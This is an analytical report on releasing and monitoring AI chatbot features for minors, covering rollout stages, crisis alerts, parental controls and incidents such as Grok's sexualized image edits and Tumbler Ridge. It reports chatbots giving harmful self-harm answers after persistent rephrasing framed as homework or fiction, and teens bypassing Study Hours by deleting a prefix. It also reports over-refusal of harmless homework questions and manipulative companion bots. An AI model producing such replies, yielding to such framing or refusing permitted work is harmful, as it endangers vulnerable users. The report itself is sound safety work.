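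By then the feature will have failed about 100 times. The wait could be much longer, with a 5% chance that no report arrives in the first 25 days.

Reviewing conversations is much faster. If trained staff read *n* random sensitive conversations, the chance that they read at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^n. This reaches 95% at 149 conversations, about a quarter of one day's total. If the reviewers notice only 80% of the failures they read, they need 186 conversations for a 95% chance of noticing at least one. The table repeats both calculations for other stages, using the same invented rates.

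| Share of minors | Sensitive conversations per day | Failures per day | Average wait for a report | Time to collect 149 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 1.2 | 83 days | 2.5 days |
| 1% | 600 | 12 | 8 days | 6 hours |
| 10% | 6,000 | 120 | 20 hours | 36 minutes |
| 100% | 60,000 | 1,200 | 2 hours | 4 minutes |

A company can learn about a fault from a very small release if it reviews conversations, but if it relies on complaints, it learns quickly only when the fault is already hurting many children.

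The company needs a classifier to find sensitive conversations, and reviewers never see the ones it misses. Reading unfiltered conversations would avoid this, but only one in 1,000 is about self-harm, so staff would have to read about 149,000 to find 149. A better compromise is to set the classifier's threshold very low when choosing conversations for review and let reviewers discard the false alarms. Reviewers will also see very private things that children have written. The company should remove names, limit who has access and decide in advance what a reviewer does if a child seems to be in immediate danger.

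Some faults are too rare to find while a feature is limited to a small share of users. In the risk assessment, one in 100 harmful replies explained a method of self-harm. With the feature released to 1% of minors, reviewers would find about one such reply every eight days, even if they read every sensitive conversation. The company has to look for these faults in testing, where it can run the most dangerous scenarios thousands of times without exposing children to them.

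Other harms take too long to appear in a two-week stage. A teenager's dependence on an AI character may develop over months, and the first two weeks of data will mostly show that the teenager enjoys it. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified in New Mexico that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments and could have measured long-term value. A company could measure long-term effects by withholding the feature from a random group of accounts for six months after everyone else gets it, then comparing the two groups' sleep, late-night use and answers to a short survey.

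### Whether minors should come last

There is a strong case for releasing a feature to adults before minors, because adults can find the ordinary faults and are generally better at recognizing a bad answer. Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, was open only to US users aged 18 or older when it launched in March 2023.

But an adults-first stage still includes some minors. At the middle threshold in the earlier age prediction example, the invented company treats 173 million accounts as adult, including 2 million that belong to minors. If it opens the feature to 1% of the accounts it treats as adult, about 20,000 minors get the adult version in the first stage. Reviewers should look for these users' conversations, which are the earliest evidence of how the adult version responds to minors.

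Making minors wait also has a drawback if, as Hallitschke and colleagues suspect, children stay with general-purpose products partly out of habit. They point to Estonia, where students got access to a national learning app, ITI, in January 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch. At the end of the program's first year, students were still using other platforms more often. The delay may not be the main reason, since students also complained that ITI asked too many questions. The researchers say nobody has yet measured the effect systematically.

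There is better evidence that the version a child uses matters. Hallitschke and colleagues cite a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students. Students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam taken without AI than students who had practiced without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of full solutions did about as well as those who had practiced without AI.

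Minors should get access last, but the company should finish their version before it opens the adult one widely. Otherwise, a curious 14-year-old can only get the adult version during the wait. Minors also need their own small release stage, because a low failure rate among adults is weak evidence for a group that writes differently, hints more and asks about different things.

### When to stop, and who holds the off switch

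The company should decide what will stop the expansion before the first stage begins, for the same reason that it sets a pass mark before testing. Suppose it approved the launch because it believed that the failure rate was 0.1%. The first 600 sensitive conversations should then contain 0.6 failures on average. A reasonable rule would be to stop if reviewers find three or more:

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 600 | Chance that the rule stops the release |
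|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 58% |
| 2% | 12 | More than 99% |

The rule rarely interrupts a feature that is as good as the company thought, and it almost always stops one that is 20 times worse. The rule is unreliable between those two points, so the company should keep reviewing the feature at each stage. The company also needs a separate rule for the most serious failures, so that a single reply explaining a method of suicide stops the expansion.

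Other warning signs can stop a launch, such as a rise in the share of minors' conversations that are about self-harm, or in minors' use after midnight on school nights. Growth and user ratings should not count as evidence of safety, because a chatbot that flatters lonely teenagers would probably do well on both.

Someone also has to be able to switch the feature off at any hour. That person should be an on-duty member of the safety or operations staff who can act without asking the product team. Switching the feature back on should require a review. An unnecessary shutdown does much less harm than a delayed one. It deprives people of a chatbot for a few hours, whereas at full release the invented feature sends minors 50 harmful replies during every hour that someone spends seeking permission.

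The switch has to be fast, and the company should time it before launch. A rollback that takes 24 hours, as OpenAI's did, would allow another 1,200 harmful replies at full release but only 12 at the 1% stage. When Meta paused its AI characters for teens, it said access would end "in the coming weeks". That may be acceptable for a planned redesign but would be far too slow in an emergency. Several smaller switches would let the person on duty turn off a single character, the memory or the whole feature for minors without taking homework help away from everyone else.

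## Safeguards that run after launch

Once a feature is open to everyone, its users have far more conversations than staff could read, so the company depends on automatic safeguards and a few people who handle the cases those safeguards find. The most urgent job is crisis detection, which means noticing that a user may be in immediate danger and getting them help. California already requires a protocol for it, and US states passed 16 chatbot laws in 2026, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

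### From a warning sign to an alert

Crisis detection starts with a classifier, which can score a single message, a whole conversation or weeks of an account's history. Scoring single messages catches a sudden statement but may miss a teenager who grows more hopeless over several weeks. Waiting for evidence to build up can catch that decline but may delay the response to a sudden statement. If the classifier misses a crisis, the teenager gets an ordinary reply, but if it is too sensitive, a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet* gets a crisis message and may learn to avoid the subject.

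The company then has to change the response. It can give the model stricter instructions, hand the conversation to a more cautious model, show a prewritten message or end the chat. Ending the chat abruptly could leave a suicidal teenager alone in a crisis, but a warm conversation that goes on for hours can take the place of real help. Common Sense Media argues that in mental health conversations the goal should be to hand the user over to human care quickly.

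For most users, that handoff begins with a helpline. A helpline is useless if it serves the wrong country, and easy to ignore if it appears after every sad remark. RAND researcher Ryan McBain wants chatbots to route people in real time to lines such as 988, the US crisis line, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*. Companies' chatbots often fail to mention a helpline at all. After ChatGPT's teen version launched, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought necessary.

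Next, a person may review the case. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check possible cases of self-harm and disordered eating before the company notifies a parent. Review prevents many false alarms, but it takes time and means that a stranger reads a child's private messages. Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a case, which leaves the child without help, or wrongly confirm one, which may reveal a secret for no reason.

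If the reviewer confirms the danger, the company can alert a parent. When OpenAI introduced these alerts in September 2025, it said it would try to reach parents through every available channel within a few hours, according to Bitdefender. The alert tells parents that their child may have mentioned self-harm and suggests how to talk about it, without quoting the child. A few hours is too long for someone in immediate danger, so the chatbot's reply and the helpline have to help before the alert arrives.

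The last step is to call emergency services. OpenAI said it may contact law enforcement if it can't reach a teen's parents and its moderators believe the teen is in danger, though Bitdefender points out that it was unclear how this would work internationally. Companies should let only trained people make this decision, because someone could die if they fail to call, and an unnecessary call could send armed police to the home of a frightened teenager who had only been writing song lyrics.

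### How many alerts a large platform would produce

The minors who use the invented feature have 60 million conversations a day. Suppose that 0.01% of these, or 6,000, show an acute crisis. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

true alerts = 6,000 × 0.90 = 5,400

false alerts = 59,994,000 × 0.001 ≈ 60,000

share of alerts that are true = 5,400 / 65,400 ≈ 8%

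At five minutes each, reviewing the 65,400 daily alerts takes 5,450 hours, or about 680 eight-hour shifts. To cover all seven days of the week, the company would need about 950 full-time reviewers, before allowing for holidays.

If the platform skipped the review and notified parents directly, and every minor had a linked parent, about 60,000 families would get a false alarm each day. That averages one per minor each year, and many parents would probably start to ignore the alerts.

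Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, as the next table shows. Its error rates are also invented.

| Threshold | Crises caught | Others flagged | Alerts per day | True alerts | Crises missed | Shifts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 10,200 | 41% | 1,800 | 106 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 65,400 | 8% | 600 | 681 |
| Low | 97% | 0.5% | 305,800 | 2% | 180 | 3,185 |

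A second automatic check works better. Suppose a slower, more expensive model reads the whole conversation behind each of the 65,400 alerts, keeps 95% of the true ones and rejects 90% of the false ones. Reviewers then get about 11,100 alerts, of which 46% are true, and need 116 shifts. The second model also misses another 270 crises a day, which brings the total missed to 870. That total could be higher, because the calculation assumes that conversations that are difficult for the first model aren't especially difficult for the second.

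The company should send the reply and show the helpline without waiting for a reviewer. Showing a helpline in about 300,000 conversations a day that don't need one does little harm, so the company can use a low threshold for showing it and a higher one for contacting a user's family.

### Whether the alerts reach parents

In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), an advocacy group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested ChatGPT's alerts. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, its researchers set up four pairs of accounts, one each in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. Each pair linked a parent to a teen registered as 13. The researchers waited at least a day after linking the accounts, then asked every teen account the same 30 questions between October 13 and 16, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and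 suicide and self-harm.

The British and Irish parents each received an alert within 15 minutes of the researchers' first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received no alerts, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. No parent was alerted about eating disorders, even though the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that subject harmful.

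OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that CCDH doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products. That doesn't explain why two parents were told nothing, though it would be a good objection to a ranking of chatbots.

The test's small size is a bigger weakness. If the alerts work on two of four accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 7% to 93%. With 100 accounts in each country, a 50% success rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, and testers could see whether the alerts really work worse in North America.

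CCDH's own summary is harsher than these results. It said ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). That claim makes sense if every conversation counts as a case, because the whole test produced three alerts. But a parent needs only one alert to know something is wrong, so half is the fairer figure. CCDH also isn't a neutral party, since it says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI.

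When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's parent alerts, it got none from more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. In total, 450 prompts triggered two alerts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). The other 448 prompts shouldn't all be counted as failures, since nobody would want a separate alert for each message.

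OpenAI replied that alerts may take hours to start working after accounts are linked and that most of the testing may have ended before then, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The testers answered that some of their accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert. OpenAI's explanation also doesn't fit CCDH's American and Canadian accounts, which had been linked for at least a day.

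The Institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. CCDH's British and Irish results count against this, because those accounts were new and their parents received alerts within minutes. Alerts may differ by country, or reviewers may disagree about similar messages. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many cases its classifier flags, how many its reviewers confirm and how long parents wait for an alert.

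In an earlier study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested which subjects lead to an alert. They had a language model write prompts in a child's voice on seven kinds of risk and revise each one up to 15 times. People then entered the prompts in ChatGPT through a child's account while the team watched the linked parent's inbox. Physical harm produced the most alerts, and pornography and health questions produced some. Privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware produced none.

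The researchers recommend alerts on more subjects, or at least letting parents choose them. A parent would want to know if someone was defrauding their child. But OpenAI promises alerts only in a few serious situations, and each added subject would bring more false alarms and expose more of a teenager's private life. The researchers also found that ChatGPT refused harmless questions about anatomy homework and online security, and parents never learned of those refusals. The team did not check its prompts with child development specialists, so real children may get different results.

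### Long conversations and the Raine case

Safeguards that work in the first few minutes can fail later. The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for a method, according to *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day*. Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. If so, the systems detected the risk without triggering the response that should have followed. His mother, Maria Raine, told NBC News that ChatGPT knew he was "suicidal with a plan" and did nothing, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

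OpenAI denies liability, arguing that Adam got around its safety features and so broke its terms of service. Even if a court accepts this argument, it is a poor guide to product design, because the safeguards are meant to protect users such as a desperate teenager who keeps rephrasing a question.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work less well in long conversations than in short ones, as parts of the model's safety training can degrade. A model might, for example, suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. That autumn, the company introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they reply. In October, it reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

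In outside testing, Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but struggled to keep appropriate boundaries in long ones, especially when teens built elaborate scenarios or tried out different personas.

The second round of CCDH's October 2026 test measured whether persistent users could get harmful answers from ChatGPT after it first responded safely. In the first round, the researchers had judged 49 of its 120 answers (41%) harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes trying to get a harmful answer in each of the other 71 tests, often by saying the question was for homework, research or fiction. By the end, 98 of the 120 tests had produced a harmful answer, including 49 of the 71 (about 69%) that were safe at first. The true share may be a little higher, because OpenAI paused the Irish teen account partway through and the team counted its unfinished attempts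 as safe.

This result and OpenAI's 95% can both be accurate, since each organization wrote its own conversations and grading rules. Neither figure measures how often ordinary teenagers get bad replies. CCDH's second round used both longer conversations and new excuses. To measure the effect of length alone, testers could send the same message as the first, 20th and 100th turn of otherwise harmless conversations.

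Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because they contain more replies. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Over 200 replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. If the rate rises to 1% after the first 20 replies, it becomes:

1 − (0.999^20 × 0.99^180) ≈ 84%

A company should record its failure rate by turn number as well as overall. If the rate rises in later turns, the company can repeat the safety instructions at intervals, lower the classifier's threshold as a conversation goes on, or start a new conversation that carries over only a short summary. The summary must mention any sign of crisis, because the model will otherwise have no record of it in the new conversation.

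### What parents can control

Parental controls at the large companies differ most in what parents can see. OpenAI shows parents the settings and occasional alerts, but never the conversations. It also lets them switch off voice, image generation and memory, and set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. Meta shows parents the topics of a teen's AI chats, and in July 2026 it said it would notify parents if their child discussed self-harm with its chatbot, according to Semafor. Read literally, Meta's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's "serious concern". On the invented feature, it would trigger alerts about 60,000 conversations a day instead of 6,000, even with a perfect classifier.

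Mosseri and Wang write that parents can limit a teen's total time on the app, including time with AI, to as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta's planned switch for turning off AI characters would leave its assistant on. Google's Family Link offers coarser control, letting a guardian turn Gemini on or off, according to Driscoll, Chen and colleagues' *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Snap lets parents see whether a teen uses My AI and turn the chatbot off.

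Teens often have a say in whether parental controls apply. A teen must agree to link their ChatGPT account to a parent's and can unlink it at any time, though the parent is notified. Supervision on Instagram and Snapchat has also worked by invitation. With Family Link, the parent decides first, and a child needs the parent's consent to use Gemini.

Some of ChatGPT's controls for teens may take effect late, and others can be bypassed. A changed setting may apply only to new conversations, so a parent who changes one during a crisis may not affect the chat still open on the teenager's phone. The Family Online Safety Institute found similar delays when it tested OpenAI's earlier controls in November 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Teens can also leave Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to guide them through homework, by deleting a short prefix from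 their message.

The setting that lets OpenAI use a teen's conversations to improve its models is on by default, but quiet hours are off until a parent sets them.

### How many families use the controls

The best evidence on uptake of parental controls comes from social media, where few families use them. Fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using the monitoring tools, and fewer than 10% of teen accounts on Instagram had supervision switched on at the end of 2022, according to the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026). Teens use an average of 40 apps, each with its own settings. The Assembly also cites research showing that wealthier, more educated families are better placed to use such tools, which suggests that the controls don't reach many of the children who need them.

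Parental controls might do somewhat better on chatbots. Teen suicides linked to chatbots have been widely publicized, and 47% of parents already use screen-time controls on smartphones, so many are willing to use a tool they can find. Most of the 24 parents whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted an alert when their child raised a sensitive subject. But parents who agree to an hour-long interview about parental controls are probably more interested in them than most, and many parents don't know that their teen uses chatbots. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* concludes, based on social media, that parental controls don't help most families.

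Parental alerts can achieve much less when few minors have a linked parent. The hypothetical classifier identifies 5,400 of the 6,000 children in acute danger each day. If 10% of minors have a linked parent, at most 540 of those cases can lead to an alert, and at 1%, at most 54 can. The real figures could be lower still, because a teenager who is hiding something has a good reason to refuse the link. Alerts are worth having for those 540 families, but a company can't count them as its main protection in a risk assessment.

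### Teens who are unsafe at home

Some teenagers have good reasons for not wanting their parents to know what they tell a chatbot. A boy whose father beats him could be in more danger if the platform alerts his parents, and a girl may be suicidal because she is afraid her family will find out that she is gay. Even in a kind family, teens who expect an alert may keep quiet, or open an adult account where nobody checks on them. Driscoll and colleagues also cite research showing that children learn less about managing risks when parents rely too heavily on restrictions.

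The strongest argument for alerting parents is that they can't help if they don't know about a problem, and that for a child in immediate danger, losing some privacy is much less harmful than the danger itself. OpenAI tries to address both safety and privacy by limiting alerts to serious situations and leaving out the child's words. This is a reasonable compromise for most families, but it doesn't protect a boy with a violent father, who may hurt him over an alert even if it doesn't quote him.

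Reviewers could handle some of these cases. If a conversation suggests that a parent is the danger, the company should be able to withhold the alert and direct the child to a child protection service instead. Reviewers would have to read enough of the conversation to notice the danger, and five minutes may be too short for that.

Another remedy is already available to ChatGPT users aged 18 or older, who can choose a "trusted contact" whom OpenAI may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. Teens can link only to one parent or guardian. Letting a 16-year-old also name an aunt or a school counselor would give OpenAI someone else to notify, and some teens who refuse to link a parent might agree to it. OpenAI would have to check that the contact was a suitable adult, since a groomer would want the role.

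Privacy also depends on what happens to the records afterward. According to Brinsa, Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and the lead bidder offered $10 million for the app on the condition that a court let users' chats move to the new owner without asking users again. Labels that mark conversations as suicidal are especially sensitive, so a company should delete them once they have served their purpose.

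### Break reminders

Break reminders are messages that suggest stopping after a long session. OpenAI made them more frequent for teens in July 2026. In October it reported that teens took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared.

The figure has no comparison group, and many of the conversations would have ended in those five minutes anyway. Suppose that 480 of 1,000 conversations stop soon after a reminder. If 400 of 1,000 equally long conversations stop in the same period without one, the reminder made a difference in only 80. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding reminders from a random group of teens and comparing how long both groups use ChatGPT over the whole day, since a teen may close one chat and open another.

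A reminder every three hours, the interval in California's first chatbot law, would never reach about 98% of teens on ChatGPT. OpenAI also reported that teens spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. On the invented feature, the reminder would still reach 2% of minors, or 400,000 children, who are probably the ones most likely to depend on the chatbot.

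Reminders to take a break are easy to add and probably do little harm, so a company may as well use them. It should switch them off when a user is in crisis, because a cheerful reminder could then sound like a dismissal.

### Checking that the safeguards still work

A model update or a fault in the email system can stop alerts without anyone noticing. A company can catch this by running its own version of CCDH's test every day. In each country, it would keep ten teen test accounts, each linked to a parent test account, send scripted crisis messages from the teen accounts and measure how long the alerts take to reach the parent accounts. Reviewers should not know which cases are tests. If half of the alerts in a country failed, the chance of all ten arriving would be about 0.1%, so the company would almost certainly notice on the first day.

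Scripted messages can't show how many real crises the classifier misses. On the invented feature, it misses 600 a day among the nearly 60 million conversations it doesn't flag, or one in 100,000. Staff would have to read about 300,000 of those conversations at random for a 95% chance of finding one miss. Reading conversations that scored just below the threshold is more practical, because most of the misses should be there. When the company learns of a real emergency from a family or a hospital, it should also check whether the classifier flagged the conversation and what happened next.

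User reports can also alert a company to problems, if someone reads them. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful replies through OpenAI's form for users in the EU. Only one of the 20 reports got a response. The share of reports answered and the response time are among the easiest figures for a company to track.

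## Responding to incidents and withdrawing a feature

User reports, alerts and tests sometimes show that a feature has hurt someone. The company then has to stop the harm, find out what caused it and tell the people who need to know. It may also have to remove the feature permanently.

### The response procedure

A full response has eight steps:

1. Detect the incident. Whoever first hears of a problem writes down the time and opens a case, even if the report looks like a mistake.
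2. Judge its severity. The person on duty asks how bad the worst result could be, how many users it could reach and whether it is still happening. One sexual image of a real child should get the highest rating at once, without anyone waiting for a count.
3. Contain it. Staff switch off the smallest part of the feature that is certain to stop the harm.
4. Preserve evidence. They save the conversations, the model version, the system instructions and the classifier scores before an update overwrites them. For abuse imagery they need legal advice first, as they do in testing.
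5. Notify others. The people harmed come first, with their parents if they are minors (unless a parent is the danger). Regulators or the police may follow.
6. Repair the cause, which may be a rushed review or a missing rule as well as a fault in the model.
7. Retest. Testers try new variations of the request that caused the harm and repeat the tests that the feature passed before launch.
8. Publish an account of what happened, how many people it affected, why the safeguards failed and what has changed.

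The steps overlap in practice. A company shouldn't delay containment to perfect its records, but it can usually copy the logs in the minutes before it changes anything.

Three measures show how quickly the company responded:

time to detection = when the company learned of the harm − when the harm began

time to containment = when the harm stopped − when the company learned of it

time to explanation = when the company explained it publicly − when the harm stopped

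How quickly a platform detects and contains an incident determines how many people get hurt. At full release, the hypothetical feature used by 20 million minors would send them 50 harmful replies an hour. If the platform took six hours to detect the problem and two more to contain it, minors would receive 400 harmful replies.

A company can easily make its results on all three measures look better than they are. It can date detection from its first meeting about a problem instead of the first complaint, or call the harm contained on the day it announces a fix. It should count from the earliest report that its staff could have acted on, and treat the harm as contained only once tests stop finding it.

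### Grok's image editing on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter a photograph of a real person with a short request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how people used this to make children appear undressed and in sexualized positions.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images on X between December 29 and January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It used a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made there in those 11 days. The 23,000 figure rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about 20% either way. The low end, about 19,000, is still more than 1,700 a day. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 abuse images, which is too definite because the true number could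 be lower and a sexualized image of someone who looks young isn't always illegal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | CCDH's count begins |
| January 2, 2026 | Grok's account posts that "lapses in safeguards" led to images of minors in minimal clothing |
| January 5 | Ofcom contacts X |
| January 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| January 9 | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers |
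| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14 | X says it has stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too |
| January 26 | The Commission opens formal proceedings |

Outsiders don't know when X's staff first learned of the images. A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its makers know, but by January 2 the press coverage was hard to miss. If the harm began at the start of the period CCDH counted, detection took roughly four days.

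Containing the problem took much longer. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported on January 7 that Grok was still making sexualized images of minors and famous women. If Grok made images of children at a constant rate, it made about 12,500 of the 23,000 after January 2. X first restricted the tool on January 9, but anyone who paid could still use it, and the separate Grok app still offered it free.

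The second restriction covered more but did not fully work either. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later in January still got sexualized pictures from most of their prompts. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. Those pictures were of adults and some may have been older than the restrictions, so they don't show that Grok was still undressing children. But given these findings, the incident should not be dated as ending with X's announcement on January 14.

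The time to explanation has no clear end date, because X's posts in January listed what it had blocked but did not explain why it had released a public image editor without those blocks. Staffing may be part of the reason, since Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that Grok's developer, xAI, sued a South Carolina man in July 2026 for allegedly making abuse imagery with Grok, while other lawsuits argued that xAI itself was responsible for such images. Suing a user may deter others, but it happens long after the image is made.

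### The Commission's question about assessment

The Commission suspects that, before the incident, X added Grok's functions without first assessing their risks and submitting a report, which EU rules require for changes with a critical impact.

Vergnolle found that X did not treat Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports. X approached the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks, and in one report it called the spread of abuse imagery a "low risk item". Based on the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concludes that Grok was either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in both cases. A company can avoid disputes over whether a feature is a separate service by assessing everything that users can reach from its app.

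An assessment could easily have anticipated that a boy might upload a classmate's photograph and ask Grok to remove her clothes. Testers could have tried the same request with pictures of consenting adults and seen the problem within minutes.

The Commission's investigation was still open on December 3, 2026. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's plan for complying with EU rules in July, but that plan appears to belong to a separate case. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes Ofcom's October warning to X, which was mainly about hate and terrorist content. Nearly a year after the incident, neither regulator's action had shown other companies what X should have done before launch.

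### Reporting abuse imagery

US law requires online providers to report apparent child abuse imagery to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Providers must report as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of the material. Since 2024 they must also report apparent child sex trafficking and attempts to entice children into sexual activity. They must keep the contents of each report for a year. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation.

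The law does not require providers to search for this material. A company that scans its generator's output will therefore find more to report than one that doesn't, and may look worse in public statistics. A high count is not in itself a sign that a company is careless.

For a generative AI feature, a useful report would include the user's request and any photograph they uploaded, and would state that the result is AI-generated. Otherwise investigators may spend days trying to identify a child who doesn't exist, or overlook the real child in the original photograph.

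The duty normally doesn't cover a child's message about a father's beatings or a user's plan to attack a school. Federal law generally lets a provider disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't require it to.

### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. According to the Government of British Columbia (2026), six of the victims died at the local secondary school, and the attack wounded 27 other people.

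OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, when she may still have been a minor. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). After a human review, OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a referral.

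Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but found the second account only after her name became public. The ban ended her conversations on the first account but did not reduce the danger to anyone in the town.

The old rule was understandably meant to avoid the many false alarms that would come from reporting every discussion of violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people discuss violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons.

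But a rule that waits for a detailed plan will miss many attackers. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of future attackers mention a target to a chatbot, 70% a weapon and 20% a date, each independently:

all three: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 7%

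at least two: 45%

Asking for two details instead of three would catch more than six times as many attackers. It would also flag many more novelists, so a larger team would have to read the conversations.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria. The letter dates the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", but OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. The date matters because, if OpenAI loosened the rule before the shooting, it could have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old one. Canada's AI minister later said the company would apply its new standards to past cases, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Any company that changes such a rule should recheck the accounts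 it recently banned, since their users are the most likely to meet the new standard.

Critics also object to who made the decision. According to Bond, lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. No court has ruled on the allegations.

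CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, makes the broader criticism that companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no enforceable consequences when they misjudge. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), published by a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes a legal duty to report clear threats and an independent group of experts for difficult cases. The paper concedes that the duty alone might not have settled a case like this one. The expert group would probably have helped more, if it could answer within hours.

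British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that the company's leaders had rejected their reviewers' advice to contact the police. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A call would have given officers a chance to intervene, but the shooting happened eight months after the ban, and nobody can be sure that they would have stopped it.

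OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police. In court, the company first argued that the victims' claims belonged in British Columbia. In November it asked the judge to dismiss them, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI also wanted the shooter's chats to stay sealed, but a California judge has ordered their release, The Canadian Press reported on December 5 in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The chats should let outsiders judge how clear the warning was.

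### Character.AI ends chat for minors

Some features stay dangerous after several rounds of repair, and the company then has to withdraw them. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her complaint alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. More families sued, and the company settled their cases in 2026.

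On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and reduced that limit over time. It also promised them other ways to create with characters, such as stories and videos. Counting only from Garcia's lawsuit, the company's time to containment was 13 months.

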